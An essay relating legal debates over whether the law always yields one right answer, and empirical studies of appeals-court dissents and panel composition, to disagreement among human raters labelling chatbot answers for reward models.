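Capps (2025), in *Does the Law Ever Run Out?*, tentatively defends the view that American law directs judges to one outcome in all or nearly all cases. By default, the party asking a court to act, usually the plaintiff, has to persuade it. If the law on the main question gives no answer, the plaintiff hasn't done so, and the defendant wins. The same default applies when the parties dispute who has to persuade whom. Raters comparing two chatbot answers have no such default, because neither answer is in the plaintiff's position. A developer could create one, such as "if nothing else decides it, choose the shorter answer." Every item would then have a required label, but on items decided by the default, the label would carry no information about quality beyond length.

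### Some cases or all of them

Hart thought judges have to choose in some cases but that rules settle most of what people do. In the 1970s and 1980s, scholars in the critical legal studies movement went much further. David Kairys wrote that legal reasoning doesn't lead competent, fair-minded people to particular results in particular cases. Charles Yablon thought an experienced advocate could always find authorities to support a client's position.

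Solum replies that a single easy case refutes the claim that the law never determines a result. For example, he says, his own first paragraph doesn't slander the novelist Gore Vidal, and someone who eats ice cream at home breaks no law. Critics can make such cases difficult by adding facts, but then they are different cases.

Solum also thinks the radicals confuse indeterminacy with underdeterminacy. In his strict sense, the law is indeterminate if a judge could square any imaginable result with it, and underdeterminate if it rules out some results but allows more than one. For example, the US Constitution requires presidents to be at least 35. One critic argued that a court might read this as a requirement of maturity and let a precocious 34-year-old serve. Solum answers that the court still couldn't let an immature 11-year-old serve. Hart's view requires only underdeterminacy, and so does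 the claim that raters may reasonably choose either of two good answers. Moyn (2024), returning to critical legal studies in the *Yale Law Journal*, also uses the term "underdeterminacy."

Ken Kress similarly argued in "Legal Indeterminacy" (1989) that easy cases are too common for radical indeterminacy to be true, and that the moderate indeterminacy that remains doesn't deprive courts of their legitimacy. People seldom go to court when the answer is obvious, so they can easily underestimate how many cases are easy. A developer who studies only the items on which raters disagree could likewise underestimate how many items have a clear answer.

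The radicals' better argument, made by Joseph Singer, is that judges' decisions can be predictable even if legal arguments don't determine them, because judges share customs and an ideology. Solum objects that judges report being constrained by rules, and that the critics must explain how social forces could produce the results without working through those rules. Singer's explanation is more plausible for raters. Six physicians might all reject an answer with a dangerous dose because of what they learned in medical school, without consulting the guidelines. Their agreement would be good evidence that the answer is bad, but it wouldn't show much about whether the guidelines determined that verdict.

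### Dworkin's burden of proof

Most American legal scholars accept the moderate view, according to Capps, but a majority of the US Supreme Court rejects it for statutes. In *Loper Bright* (2024), the Court held that judges may not defer to a government agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The majority wrote that even impenetrable statutes have "a single, best meaning," while Justice Elena Kagan, dissenting, treated some ambiguities as places where Congress's instructions had run out. Showalter's *Justices Reject Law-Runs-Out Theory* (2025) describes a case in which the justices split over a statutory phrase. The majority still reached an answer using the phrase's meaning, its background and precedent, so a dissent doesn't by itself show that there was nothing to reason from.

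Dworkin turned this point into a general argument. Suppose someone wonders whether abortion is wicked. They might conclude that it is, that it isn't, or that there is no answer, or they might remain uncertain. Only uncertainty is justified simply by finding no argument convincing. Saying "there is no right answer" rules out both of the other conclusions, so it needs an argument too, though people who say it often think they are being just as modest as those who remain uncertain.

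The same holds for an observer of other people's disagreements. If one person says abortion is wicked, another says it isn't and a third says there is no answer, the observer has three rival positions to choose from. Their disagreement is no reason to side with the third person.

Dworkin also argued that the reason for saying a question has no correct answer has to come from the subject itself. He refused to rank Picasso against Beethoven, for example, because he thought artistic achievement is a response to a particular tradition, so only very large differences can be compared across traditions. He could therefore rank Shakespeare above the painter Jasper Johns, but not one supreme genius above another in a different art. He admitted that this wouldn't convince everyone and that he might change his mind. In law, simple forms of positivism provide such a reason, because under them only past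 official decisions count, and sometimes there are none. Dworkin complained that most scholars who found it obvious that hard cases lack correct answers didn't hold any such theory.

The distinction affects what people should do. Dworkin gives the example of the Catholic Church's advice that even people who are unsure whether a fetus is a person should oppose abortion, because a mistake would be terrible. This reasoning doesn't apply to someone convinced that there is no answer, since they have no mistake to fear. Likewise, a developer who is unsure whether the tired user needs a warning has reason to be cautious and look for more evidence, but one who concludes that neither answer is better does not.

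Concluding that there is no right answer also means making a moral judgment. *Dworkin's 'one-right-answer' thesis* (2016) explains that denying there is any truth about whether an act is wrong amounts to saying that the act is permissible. A developer who decides that there is no right answer between the alarming reply and the reassuring one has judged that either would be acceptable to send to the user.

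Dworkin added that a question can change once somebody has to act on it. If Congress ordered a statue of Picasso or Beethoven, whichever was greater, officials could consider which choice would do more to encourage interest in the arts. That question might have a good answer even if the question of who was the greater artist had none. A chatbot always has to reply somehow, so the practical question is which answer to give a particular user, who may have no doctor to follow up with. Even if nobody can rank two answers as medical writing, it may be easy to tell which is the better reply to that user.

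### Can defenders of indeterminacy meet it?

Persistent disagreement isn't enough to show that a question has no correct answer. Continents do move, yet geologists argued about it for about fifty years. A long dispute may mean that evidence is missing or that people started from different theories. Dworkin also didn't expect anyone to find cases without answers by searching law reports, because majority and dissenting opinions both argue that one side has the better case.

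Defenders of this view need to explain why nothing available could settle the question. They can often do this for gaps and unranked instructions, because developers can reread the guidelines and ask the people who wrote them. If the writers say they never considered users who mix two languages, whatever they decide next is a new rule, as Hart described. Dworkin could answer that the guidelines' general purpose, or professional standards, already favored one answer, so defenders have to rule that out too. That is feasible for a short document but much harder for the whole of American law.

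Vagueness and incommensurability are more difficult. Capps discusses a test under which US courts weigh a voting law's burden on voters against the government's reasons for the law. If polling stations open at 6 a.m., closing them at 9 p.m. is clearly acceptable, and closing them at 6:01 a.m. clearly isn't. Capps defends the idea that somewhere in between, a single extra minute makes the closing time acceptable, although nobody can know which minute.

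That sounds odd, but a middle zone in which neither side outweighs the other has the same problem twice, because one minute must mark where the zone begins and another where it ends. Blurring those two edges with further zones creates four edges, and blurring those creates eight. Endicott rejects the idea of a zone with edges, but Capps replies that a class of cases in which we should assert neither verdict looks very much like one. Capps also notes that people easily make some comparisons between very different values. For instance, curing someone's debilitating disease is better than learning how often George Washington blinked on a given day. So the lack of a common unit doesn't, by itself, prevent comparison.

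These arguments weaken any confident claim that a vague standard must leave some cases without an answer. But they don't show that a hidden answer exists, and Dworkin's demand applies to that claim too. Anyone who thinks an answer stops being concise at exactly 413 words should be able to explain why. Legal practice might contain enough material to fix such a line, but rating guidelines probably don't. When raters disagree, the default is still that we don't know whether there is a correct answer, but the case for indeterminacy is easier to make there than in law.

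### Ties and answers that cannot be ranked

If an item has no single correct answer, a reward model could represent that in several ways. It could treat two answers as tied, meaning exactly equally good, which a Bradley–Terry model does by giving them the same score. It could also represent a set of acceptable answers, where a rater may choose any answer in the set and must reject the rest. Both replies to the tired user might be in the set, but a third telling the user that they have a brain tumor would not. For scores, the model could use a range, such as six to eight out of ten for a memo that a lawyer could reasonably give any of those scores. Unlike a margin of error, this range doesn't assume that there is one true score.

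Two acceptable answers need not be equally good. Suppose the clumsy sentence in answer A is corrected, and every physician prefers the corrected version, A+, to A. A physician who still can't choose between A+ and B doesn't regard A and B as equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

The test can rule out a tie in a physician's judgment, but it doesn't prove that the answers have no ranking. Someone who thinks either A or B is better, but doesn't know which, wouldn't expect one corrected sentence to settle it. Researchers also have to test each rater separately. If half of a panel firmly prefers A and the other half firmly prefers B, correcting the sentence may leave the panel evenly split even though every physician on it can rank the answers.

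A reward model that gives each answer one score can't represent two answers that are unranked in this way. Suppose raters choose A+ over A 90% of the time but split evenly between A and B, and also between A+ and B. Equal scores for A and B would imply that A+ beats B 90% of the time. With the same number of comparisons for each pair, the best-fitting scores put B about 0.58 points above A, and A+ about 0.58 points above B:

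| Comparison | Raters' choices | Model's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| A+ over A | 90% | 76% |
| A+ over B | 50% | 64% |
| B over A | 50% | 64% |

The model scores A+ above B and B above A, although the raters expressed neither preference. It also understates the one preference they did express. Training a chatbot on these scores will steer it away from B, even though raters chose B as often as A+.

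Treating every even split as a tie causes a different problem. A developer might replace A+ with B because raters were evenly split between them, and later replace B with A for the same reason. The chatbot would then give A, the clumsy version that everyone thought was worse than A+. To avoid this, the developer has to compare each answer with all the alternatives and drop it if raters clearly prefer one of them. That removes A, because raters prefer A+, and keeps both A+ and B.

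## The view that the answer depends on who is asked

Dworkin and Hart disagreed about whether the law always supplies an answer, but both asked what a judge ought to do. The American legal realists, most influential in the 1920s and 1930s, instead asked what judges actually do. A lawyer's client wants to know whether they will win, and that can depend on which judge hears the case.

### Law as a prediction

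The legal realists started from Oliver Wendell Holmes's *The Path of the Law* (1897), which suggested looking at law as a bad man would. A bad man wants to know whether a court will penalize him, and doesn't care about ethics or the axioms from which a textbook derives his duties. Holmes used "the law" to mean "prophecies of what the courts will do in fact, and nothing more pretentious." On this view, a legal duty is a prediction that someone who does certain things will suffer for it in court.

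Holmes thought judges disagree because their logic rests on a judgment, often unconscious, about which social aims matter more. He complained that people blame dissent on carelessness, as if the judges would agree once one side corrected its sums. In his day, judges told juries that an employer was not liable to an injured worker unless the employer had been negligent, and juries generally found for the worker anyway. The judges were following the law's traditional policy of limiting liability to harm that a prudent person might have foreseen, while much of the community wanted some people to guarantee the safety of those they dealt with. Holmes thought a decision on such a question can only "embody the preference of a given body in a given time and place."

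Jerome Frank, a lawyer who later became a federal appeals judge, shifted attention from courts to the individual judge. Paul (1957), in *Jerome Frank's Attack on the "Myth" of Legal Certainty*, quotes his formula: "The law of any case is what the judge decides." Frank argued that until a judge decides, lawyers can only guess at the law. He didn't deny that rules exist, and he insisted that lawyers must study them, but he thought they were a small part of what judges use. He suspected that people believe in legal certainty because they want the law to replace the infallible father of their childhood. Even if he was right about the motive, the belief could still be true.

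If law is whatever courts decide, a lower court can still be mistaken, in the sense that a higher court will reverse it. On this view, Elmer Palmer had the law on his side after the 1887 appeal, but not two years later. No court can reverse the highest one. John Chipman Gray (a forerunner of the realists, not the judge who dissented in *Riggs*) concluded in *A Realist Conception of Law* that if the "half-a-dozen old gentlemen" on a country's highest court refuse to follow a rule, it isn't law in that country, even if some of them are not very bright. Critics may call the decision cruel or foolish, and Holmes agreed that courts enforce bad laws, but on this view critics can't say that the court got the law wrong.

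Hart answered the realists in the same chapter as his park example. A scorer's ruling in a game is final, but players can still say that the scorer misapplied the scoring rule. If the score were whatever the scorer chose to announce, they would be playing a different game. Hart's objection counts against the realists' definition of law, but not against their observations about judges.

A reward model predicts which answers raters will choose, much as a lawyer, in Oliver Wendell Holmes's account of law, predicts what a court will decide. If developers test it only on votes they held back from training, a model that predicts every vote gets a perfect score even where the raters were wrong. In effect, the better answer is whichever one this panel would choose, whatever the developers believe about correct answers. That definition doesn't help the raters themselves, because a physician who can't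 decide between two answers learns nothing from hearing that the better one is the one physicians choose.

### Keeping groups' labels apart

Researchers who work with labeled data have a view called perspectivism, which resembles realism. Sirotkina (2026), in *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder*, describes its weak and strong forms, which Cabitza and colleagues distinguished in 2023. Weak perspectivists assume that a correct answer exists and that some raters come closer to it than others. They may weight raters differently, as Dawid and Skene's method does, but they still produce one label. Strong perspectivists hold that several answers can be valid and that correctness is relative to a group, so they keep the full distribution of labels. They still accept a single correct answer for factual tasks, such as recording whether a bill passed.

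*HS-Brexit* is a dataset of 1,120 tweets about Brexit and immigration. According to *The Impact of Annotator Personas on LLM Behavior Across the Perspectivism Spectrum* (2025), three of its raters were Muslims and first- or second-generation immigrants to the UK, and the other three were researchers with a Western background. Suppose the first three call a tweet hateful and the other three don't. The soft label would be 50%, but it could also be 50% if raters disagreed within each group. Separate labels would show that the disagreement is between the groups, although three people per group are too few to show what immigrants or researchers in general think.

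Until recently, few datasets recorded who the raters were, which made this kind of analysis difficult. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that researchers have since released more datasets that do. Sirotkina's data consist of about 82,000 ratings of 1,264 political images by 5,575 US adults. Her classifier predicts which audiences will rate an image more favorably, rather than giving the image a single score. The identities that divide people vary from image to image. One photograph might divide Democrats from Republicans, while another divides men from women and a third hardly divides anyone. A developer who sorts raters only by party will therefore miss some splits.

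### Choosing the jury and the voting rule

Once a developer has separate labels, someone has to decide which ones the system should follow. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has the developer make that choice explicitly. Its system learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new comment. The developer then specifies a jury, for example six men and six women, divided equally among four racial groups. The system repeatedly draws jurors who fit the description, predicts their votes and combines the results. The output might be that 58% of such a jury would call a comment toxic. The system can also find the smallest change in the jury's make-up that would reverse the verdict.

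They modeled individuals so that no group would appear to hold a single opinion. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) likewise notes other researchers' concerns about using demographic data to predict what people will do.

Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as the juries implicit in a large toxicity dataset. Using the moderators' juries changed 14% of the classifications, so most verdicts stayed the same despite a large change in who was voting. The 14% figure doesn't show which juries did better on the comments whose classification changed.

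The same jurors can produce different results under different voting rules. Suppose nine raters rank a blunt answer, a gentle answer and one in between:

| Raters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Blunt | In between | Gentle |
| 3 | Gentle | In between | Blunt |
| 2 | In between | Gentle | Blunt |

The winner depends on the voting rule, and the rankings alone don't determine which rule to use. The blunt answer wins if only first choices count. The gentle answer wins, five votes to four, in a runoff between the two answers with the most first choices. The answer in between beats each of the others head-to-head.

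Social choice theory studies rules for combining people's judgments, and Vincent Conitzer and colleagues argued in 2024 that it should guide how developers combine human feedback. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as treating the choice of rule as a normative decision, which developers must justify to people.

Chua and colleagues questioned whether a prompt should have a single winning answer. They gave each of 107 prompts to three Malaysian participants, who marked each of three answers as acceptable or not. On 79% of the prompts, at least two answers had majority support, so choosing one winner would have discarded others that most participants accepted. Much of that result comes from leniency, since participants accepted 65% of the answers they saw. If they had accepted answers at random at that rate, about 80% of prompts would have had two or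 more answers with majority support. The 79% figure is therefore not evidence that acceptance followed cultural lines, though the participants' written reasons give some evidence of it.

One of their examples is when Malaysia became independent. Some people say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others say 1963, when Malaya joined Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. Each date is correct for a different event. A chatbot can explain both, and nobody has to conclude that the date depends on who is asked.

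### Three claims about who is asked

"It depends on who you ask" can mean that raters' traits predict their votes, that there is no truth apart from raters' standpoints, or that choosing the panel is a question of legitimate authority. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported the others.

There is good evidence that raters' traits predict their votes. *P1SCO* (2026) analyzed more than 28,000 labels that people gave to social interactions on Instagram, YouTube and Reddit. Gender, age, political ideology, nationality and personality all helped predict the labels, and people with similar backgrounds agreed with one another more than the whole group did. With that many labels, even a small difference can be statistically significant. *P1SCO* concludes that the differences reflect genuine diversity in how people perceive social life, but the correlation could also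 have other explanations.

We would expect raters' traits to correlate with their votes under any of the three views of disagreement. Inexperienced radiologists may make more random mistakes than experienced ones when looking for fractures, so experience predicts who will miss the correct answer even though the disagreement is noise. Mistakes can also be systematic, as with the emergency physicians who favored the alarming answer because of their training. Or the guidelines may permit two answers, and family doctors may habitually choose one while surgeons choose the other. Specialty then predicts the vote, although neither answer is required.

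Raters may also be answering different questions. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one person may take "helpful" to mean informative and another, emotionally supportive. If older raters tended toward the first reading, age would predict votes, even if everyone would agree once the developer explained which meaning it intended.

Disagreement between two groups doesn't by itself show that both are right, so the claim that there is no truth apart from standpoints needs a separate argument. Choosing the group is also a problem, because a rater may be a woman, a Republican, an immigrant and a nurse, and those groups may give different verdicts on the same image. If immigrants split 60 to 40 on a tweet, it is unclear what would be correct "for immigrants." Following the majority overrides a minority, which is what perspectivists object to in ordinary labeling. Dividing the group further eventually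 leaves a separate correct answer for each individual, so no rater can ever be wrong.

A perspectivist could reply that some words describe people's reactions. If "offensive" means offensive to a particular community, then that community's reactions determine whether a tweet is offensive. This is plausible, but the question then has a correct answer. Whether most British Muslims find a tweet offensive is a fact, and any rater can get it wrong, including a British Muslim who is unusually hard to offend.

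Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) separates three roles that raters can have. They may extend the developer's own judgments to new cases, and the developer can then overrule them whenever they depart from its wishes. They may supply evidence about a fact or about a community's views. Or they may have the authority to decide, which gives the developer a reason to follow their decision because of who they are, whether or not it is correct. Coyne doubts that one rater could have such authority. A random or representative group might, if the developer agreed to be bound by its decision.

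Someone who believes in correct answers can accept all of this. Coyne considers whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. Coyne recommends letting a representative panel decide, because refusing raises a question of democratic legitimacy, but the panel's decision wouldn't change the fact of who won. Similarly, even if *Riggs* had a right answer, the judgment would have bound the parties if the court had missed it.

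Coyne classes jury learning as an exercise of authority, but it fits Coyne's own conditions badly. The developer can choose any jury, so the jury need not be random or representative, and the "votes" are predictions about people who never saw the comment. The developer therefore seems to hold most of the power. This creates a risk of what Coyne calls responsibility laundering, where a developer presents a decision as the raters' while keeping control of it.

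### A bridge and a dying patient

Suppose three of five structural engineers judge that a bridge is safe and two judge that it isn't, because they disagree about how fast cracks are growing in a steel beam. Replacing two engineers might reverse the vote, but the cracks would still grow at the same rate. Measuring the cracks again would be more useful than keeping separate labels for engineers who think the bridge is safe and engineers who don't.

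"Safe" also includes a judgment about acceptable risk. The engineers might agree that the bridge has a 1 in 5,000 chance of failing this year and disagree about whether to keep it open. More measurements wouldn't settle that dispute, and engineering training doesn't give them any special right to settle it, since the people who rely on the bridge bear both the risk of crossing it and the loss if it closes. A public authority can set the limit, and then the engineers can say whether the bridge meets it. So even in a case that looks purely technical, part of the answer may depend on who has the authority to give it.

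Suppose a patient with advanced cancer asks a chatbot how long they have. One reply gives the typical survival time right away, and the other first asks how much the patient wants to know. Five doctors split three to two over which reply is better. The view that the answer depends on who is asked is more plausible here, because the doctors may agree about the prognosis and still weigh honesty against comfort differently because of their training, religion or experience with their own families.

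Even so, part of this disagreement is factual. The doctors may disagree about how much distress a blunt reply causes, or whether patients who hear a numerical prognosis early make better plans. Some replies are also plainly wrong, such as telling the patient that they will recover, so the doctors' standpoints matter only in choosing among the rest.

The patient has the best claim to choose among those replies but isn't on the panel. If this patient wants the number at once, the blunt reply is better for them, even if all five doctors would have preferred a gentle one. Coyne generally leaves questions of style, such as whether a chatbot sounds excited or neutral, to developers, arguing that nobody else has standing to decide them. That reasoning doesn't apply to a dying patient, who has far more at stake in the tone of the reply than the developer does.

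Neither case supports the claim that there is no truth apart from standpoints. Someone could accept everything above and still think that there is one best reply for this patient, and that it depends on what the patient wants rather than on what the raters are like.

### What expertise is for

If the answer depends on who is asked, asking experts may seem pointless. A panel of commuters would also give an answer about the bridge, and on Frank's definition, a panel with the power to decide needs no further support for its decision.

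Defenders of the panel view can reply that they would admit only competent people but let their values differ. Only people who can estimate how cracks grow would judge the beam, and only people who understand the prognosis would judge the medical content of a reply. The panel could still include both cautious and bold engineers, or doctors who favor bluntness and doctors who don't. This answers the objection only for someone who accepts that there are facts for competent people to know. A person who thinks all correctness is relative to a group has no neutral way to say who is competent.

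It is difficult to test raters' competence without also selecting for their values. When OpenAI hired raters for InstructGPT, a 2022 model that preceded ChatGPT, it screened them partly by how often they agreed with its researchers, as Coyne recounts. That made sense because the researchers said openly that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. A developer that wanted independent judgments would defeat its purpose by using the same test. It could instead test doctors on drug interactions, where a wrong answer shows a lack of knowledge, and leave out questions about how to break bad news, where an unpopular answer may only reflect different priorities.

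Raters can also be competent without professional training. The immigrant raters of the Brexit tweets might recognize a coded insult that the researchers would miss. A developer who believed in correct answers would then have reason to give their votes more weight, because they would be better at detecting something that is really there. Coyne similarly argues that people in the right position can often foresee harm that outsiders can't. Patients may know better than doctors how a sentence about survival sounds to someone hearing it for the first time.

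Restricting the panel to experts also weakens its claim to authority. Doctors aren't a representative sample of the people who will use a medical chatbot, and their expertise in prognosis doesn't give them the authority to decide how to balance comfort against candor. Coyne proposes dividing the rating task, so that experts supply evidence on matters such as dosage while other people decide matters on which they have standing. Somebody still has to decide how much weight each part gets when an accurate answer is also harsh, and Coyne acknowledges that setting those weights raises the same question about evidence and authority.

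## What judges' dissents and panel assignments show

The US courts of appeals assign judges to panels almost at random, so researchers can use the courts' records to measure how much a decision depends on which judges hear the case. The records also show how often judges on the same panel openly disagree.

### How often judges dissent

Appeals judges rarely dissent. Epstein, Landes and Posner, in *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (2011), found dissents in about 2.6% of the cases that appeals courts decided on the merits between 1990 and 2007. Many of those decisions were unpublished, and judges seldom dissent from a ruling that can't serve as precedent. In a random sample of 1,025 published opinions from 1989 to 1991, the dissent rate was 7.8%. In the Supreme Court it was about 62%.

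Dissents are rare partly because many appeals are easy. *The Pervasive Influence of Political Composition on Circuit Court Decisions* (Cohen, 2024) covers about 670,000 decisions from 1985 to 2020. Panels reversed the lower court at least in part, or sent the case back, in about 16% of them. If three judges each voted that way independently in 16% of cases, about 40% of panels would split, but only about 3% did. Judges on the same panel must therefore be responding to something in common, which could be the merits of the case or one another's views.

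### Why a judge who disagrees may keep quiet

Epstein and colleagues think judges often disagree without dissenting, a habit they call dissent aversion. A dissent takes time to write and makes work for the majority, whose author usually has to answer it. In their sample, majority opinions were about 1,400 words longer when a judge dissented, after adjusting for factors such as whether the panel reversed the lower court. Colleagues who resent the extra work may be less accommodating in the next case.

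In return, the dissenter gets little influence. Later decisions in the same circuit never cited 72 of the sample's 80 dissents. The Supreme Court takes 9.0% of cases with a dissent and 1.7% of those without one, though some of the cases with dissents would have attracted its attention anyway.

Their model shows how much disagreement a low dissent rate could hide. Take a circuit with five judges appointed by Republican presidents and seven appointed by Democrats. If the court draws panels at random, about 80% include judges from both parties. Suppose Republican appointees favor the conservative side in 70% of cases, and Democratic appointees favor it in 30%, all of them cases in which the Republican appointees do too. A lone judge then disagrees with two colleagues from the other party in 40% of cases. If judges publish a quarter of these disagreements, the dissent rate is

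$$0.80 \times 0.40 \times 0.25 = 0.08$$

or 8%, close to the real rate for published opinions. But a circuit whose two groups disagreed in only 10% of cases, and always said so, would have the same 8% rate. The dissent rate can't distinguish a court that hides most of its disagreement from one that has little to hide.

Withholding dissents also changes a judge's voting record. In a circuit with ten Republican appointees and two Democratic ones, a Democratic appointee who never dissented would vote for the conservative side about 63% of the time while privately favoring it only 30% of the time.

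To test the model, Epstein and colleagues compared the twelve regional circuits from 1990 to 2006. Dissent rates ranged from 1.1% in the Eleventh Circuit to 4.8% in the Sixth, and averaged 2.8%. Having 10% more cases per judge was associated with a dissent rate about 7% lower (for example, 2.6% instead of 2.8%). Having 10% more judges was associated with a rate about 6.5% higher, which fits the idea that people take more care with colleagues they sit with often. Rates were also higher in circuits whose judges were further apart ideologically.

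The caseload result may also arise because a growing docket contains more routine appeals, which would lower the dissent rate even if judges voiced every disagreement. The Fifth Circuit's history doesn't rule this out. Its dissent rate fell from 3.6% to 1.7% after Congress divided it in the early 1980s, but Epstein and colleagues attribute the drop to a surge in cases per judge, not to the smaller number of judges.

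A similar doubt applies to their comparison with the Supreme Court. Nine judges have more chances to disagree than three. If each judge independently favored the appellant 90% of the time, 27% of three-judge panels would divide, and so would 61% of nine-judge courts. The larger court size would therefore roughly double the rate of disagreement, but the Supreme Court's dissent rate is about eight times that of published appeals. Epstein and colleagues attribute much of the rest to weaker dissent aversion among the justices, who each write only eight to ten majority opinions a year, against 54 for an appeals judge. But the justices also choose their cases and tend to choose hard ones.

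A judge may also have no need to dissent if the prospect of a dissent leads the majority to change its decision. Counting only dissents therefore underestimates such a judge's influence. In a 2014 study of death-penalty appeals, Deborah Beim and Jonathan Kastellec found that ideologically mixed panels decided differently from uniform ones.

### Which disputes reach a panel

The dissent rate also depends on which disputes reach court. George Priest and Benjamin Klein set out the standard theory in 1984. Suppose a plaintiff is suing for $100,000 and a trial would cost each side $10,000. If both sides think the plaintiff has a 90% chance of winning, the plaintiff expects to net $80,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to spend $100,000, so any settlement between those figures suits both. If instead the plaintiff puts the chance at 70% and the defendant puts it at 40%, the plaintiff won't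 take less than $60,000 and the defendant won't pay more than $50,000, so they go to trial. Such a gap is more likely when the law or the facts are unclear, so clear disputes tend to settle.

In the early 1980s, Frank Easterbrook, a law professor who later became an appeals judge, argued that the Supreme Court's dissent rate can stay level while the law becomes clearer. Once the justices have answered a question clearly, he reasoned, people stop litigating it and bring questions that are still open.

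In *Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (2004), Sunstein, Schkade and Ellman apply the same reasoning to each stage of a lawsuit. They expect Republican and Democratic appointees to agree almost always about disputes that nobody litigates, less often about those that go to trial, and less often still about those that someone thinks worth appealing.

This sorting is far from complete. Under the simplest version of Priest and Klein's theory, each side should win about half of the cases that reach a decision, but appellants win much less often. Many of them are prisoners or convicted defendants, who have a lot to gain from an appeal even when they are unlikely to win. Easy cases do reach the panels, and many judges estimate that only about 10% of cases are hard.

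Clear disputes tend to settle, so appeals contain more disagreement than legal questions in general do. The dissent rate understates the disagreement in those appeals, though, because judges don't always voice it. In rating projects, the choice of which answers to compare also affects how often raters disagree. Two answers from the same chatbot are often close in quality, so raters will probably split over them more often than over one answer from a good system and one from a poor system.

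### How hard a case feels

Asking people how hard a case is may not get around these problems. When researchers recently asked laypeople and judges, they found in both groups that the larger the majority, the easier its members found the case on average. People in the minority found the case harder when there were fewer of them. Someone who finds a case unusually hard may therefore be giving an answer that almost everyone else would reject, rather than facing a toss-up.

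These difficulty ratings predict what other people think rather than who is right. In 1980, a physician who correctly suspected that bacteria cause stomach ulcers might have found the question hard because other physicians disagreed.

Recorded votes are another possible measure of difficulty. *Through the Lens of Split Vote* presents a dataset of European Court of Human Rights cases that includes how many judges voted each way. The researchers sorted the disagreements into types and tested whether the confidence of models that classify case outcomes matched the judges' division. The match was limited, so developers can't assume that training a model on outcomes will make it unsure where experts are divided. The paper treats split votes as a sign of disagreement and of differing values, which they may well be. But these judges deliberate before they vote, and a six-to-one result doesn't mean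 only one judge had doubts.

### How results change with the panel

Sunstein and colleagues collected 4,958 published panel decisions, with 14,874 individual votes, on politically contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental regulation. They used the party of the president who appointed each judge as a rough measure of that judge's ideology.

They tested three hypotheses. Under ideological voting, Democratic appointees favor the liberal side more often than Republican appointees do. Under ideological dampening, judges show less of their own side's tendency when they sit with two appointees of the other party. Under ideological amplification, they show more of it when they sit with two appointees of their own. All three held in most of the subjects. The shares of liberal votes below leave out the subjects in which party made little difference:

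| Judge appointed by | With two Republican appointees | With one of each | With two Democratic appointees |
|---|---|---|---|
| A Democrat | 45% | 51% | 63% |
| A Republican | 30% | 35% | 44% |

A Republican appointee sitting with two Democratic appointees voted much like a Democratic appointee sitting with two Republican appointees. Over the whole sample, colleagues' party shifted a judge's votes by 14 percentage points, and the judge's own party by 13.

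Republican and Democratic appointees voted almost alike in criminal appeals, claims that the government had taken private property without compensation, and challenges to Congress's power to regulate commerce. In the commerce cases, Republican appointees voted to uphold the federal law 95% of the time and Democratic appointees 99%. In abortion and death-penalty cases, a judge's own party mattered a great deal, but the party of the other judges on the panel made little difference. Democratic appointees voted for the pro-choice side 70% of the time, compared with 49% for Republican appointees. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that judges vote according to their convictions on these two subjects. Their sample contained only 181 death-penalty cases, so it doesn't rule out the influence of fellow judges that Beim and Kastellec later found.

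Cohen's larger dataset also showed a difference in criminal appeals. Among about 200,000 of them, all-Republican panels favored the defendant 11% of the time and all-Democratic panels 16% of the time. The earlier study had 1,176 criminal cases from three circuits, so it could easily have missed a difference of that size.

Cohen expected Democratic appointees to side more often with whichever party seemed weaker, such as a prisoner suing prison officials or a person suing a company. In the roughly 550,000 cases with a seemingly weaker party, that party won about 13% of the time before an all-Republican panel and 20% before an all-Democratic one, after allowing for the circuit, the year, the type of appeal and other factors. This proportional rise of about 55% was similar in politically charged and other civil cases, and in published and unpublished decisions.

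Panels with more Democratic appointees reversed less often when the stronger party appealed in criminal cases or in suits between individuals and institutions, so a general tendency to reverse lower courts doesn't fully explain the pattern. These panels did reverse more often in about 80,000 civil cases between parties of seemingly equal strength, which Cohen interprets as less deference to trial judges.

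Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler (2026), in *Does Party Affiliation Trump Appointing President?*, extended the evidence to 32,771 panels from 2017 to 2025. They used a language model to classify results as liberal or conservative under fixed rules, so that a decision for a criminal defendant, for example, always counts as liberal. In the table below, the first column of results comes from Sunstein's team, the second gives Cohen's raw figures before adjustment, and the last gives Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler's estimates for panels without Trump appointees:

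| Panel | Liberal result, contested subjects, to 2002 | Weaker party wins, 1985–2020 | Conservative result, published cases, 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three Republican appointees | 34% | 15% | 68% |
| Two Republican, one Democratic | 39% | 16% | 62% |
| One Republican, two Democratic | 50% | 17% | 53% |
| Three Democratic appointees | 61% | 20% | 46% |

In the two older datasets, a lone Republican appointee seems to restrain a Democratic majority more than a lone Democratic appointee restrains a Republican one. In the newest data, the two effects are about equal.

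The party difference has changed over time. Kastellec and Sapiro-Gheiler found little difference between panels of different party makeup until the middle of the twentieth century. From 1970 to 2025, the gap between all-Republican and all-Democratic panels grew from about 5 percentage points to about 20. The gap more likely grew because presidents chose judges who were further apart ideologically, or because the mix of cases changed, than because the law became four times less determinate.

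Party differences aren't inevitable on a politically chosen court, either. Political parties openly select the judges of Germany's Constitutional Court, but *Is the German Constitutional Court Partisan?* (Engel, 2026) found little evidence that the judges' party ties predict its decisions. Chambers of three judges decide about 90% of the court's cases. If the three don't all agree, the case goes to a larger group of judges, so each member can veto a chamber's decision.

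In *Judges Judging Judges*, Cohen and Dehejia (2024) studied more than 400,000 US appeals and found that a panel's decision increasingly depends on whether its judges are politically aligned with the trial judge. This could be favoritism, or judges from one side may more often find the other side's legal reasoning wrong.

### Judge Edwards's objection

Harry Edwards, a former chief judge of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., has long rejected political readings of such data. Patricia Wald, who held the same post, also rejected them. Cohen quotes Edwards's view that "it is the law—and not the personal politics of individual judges" that controls most appeals.

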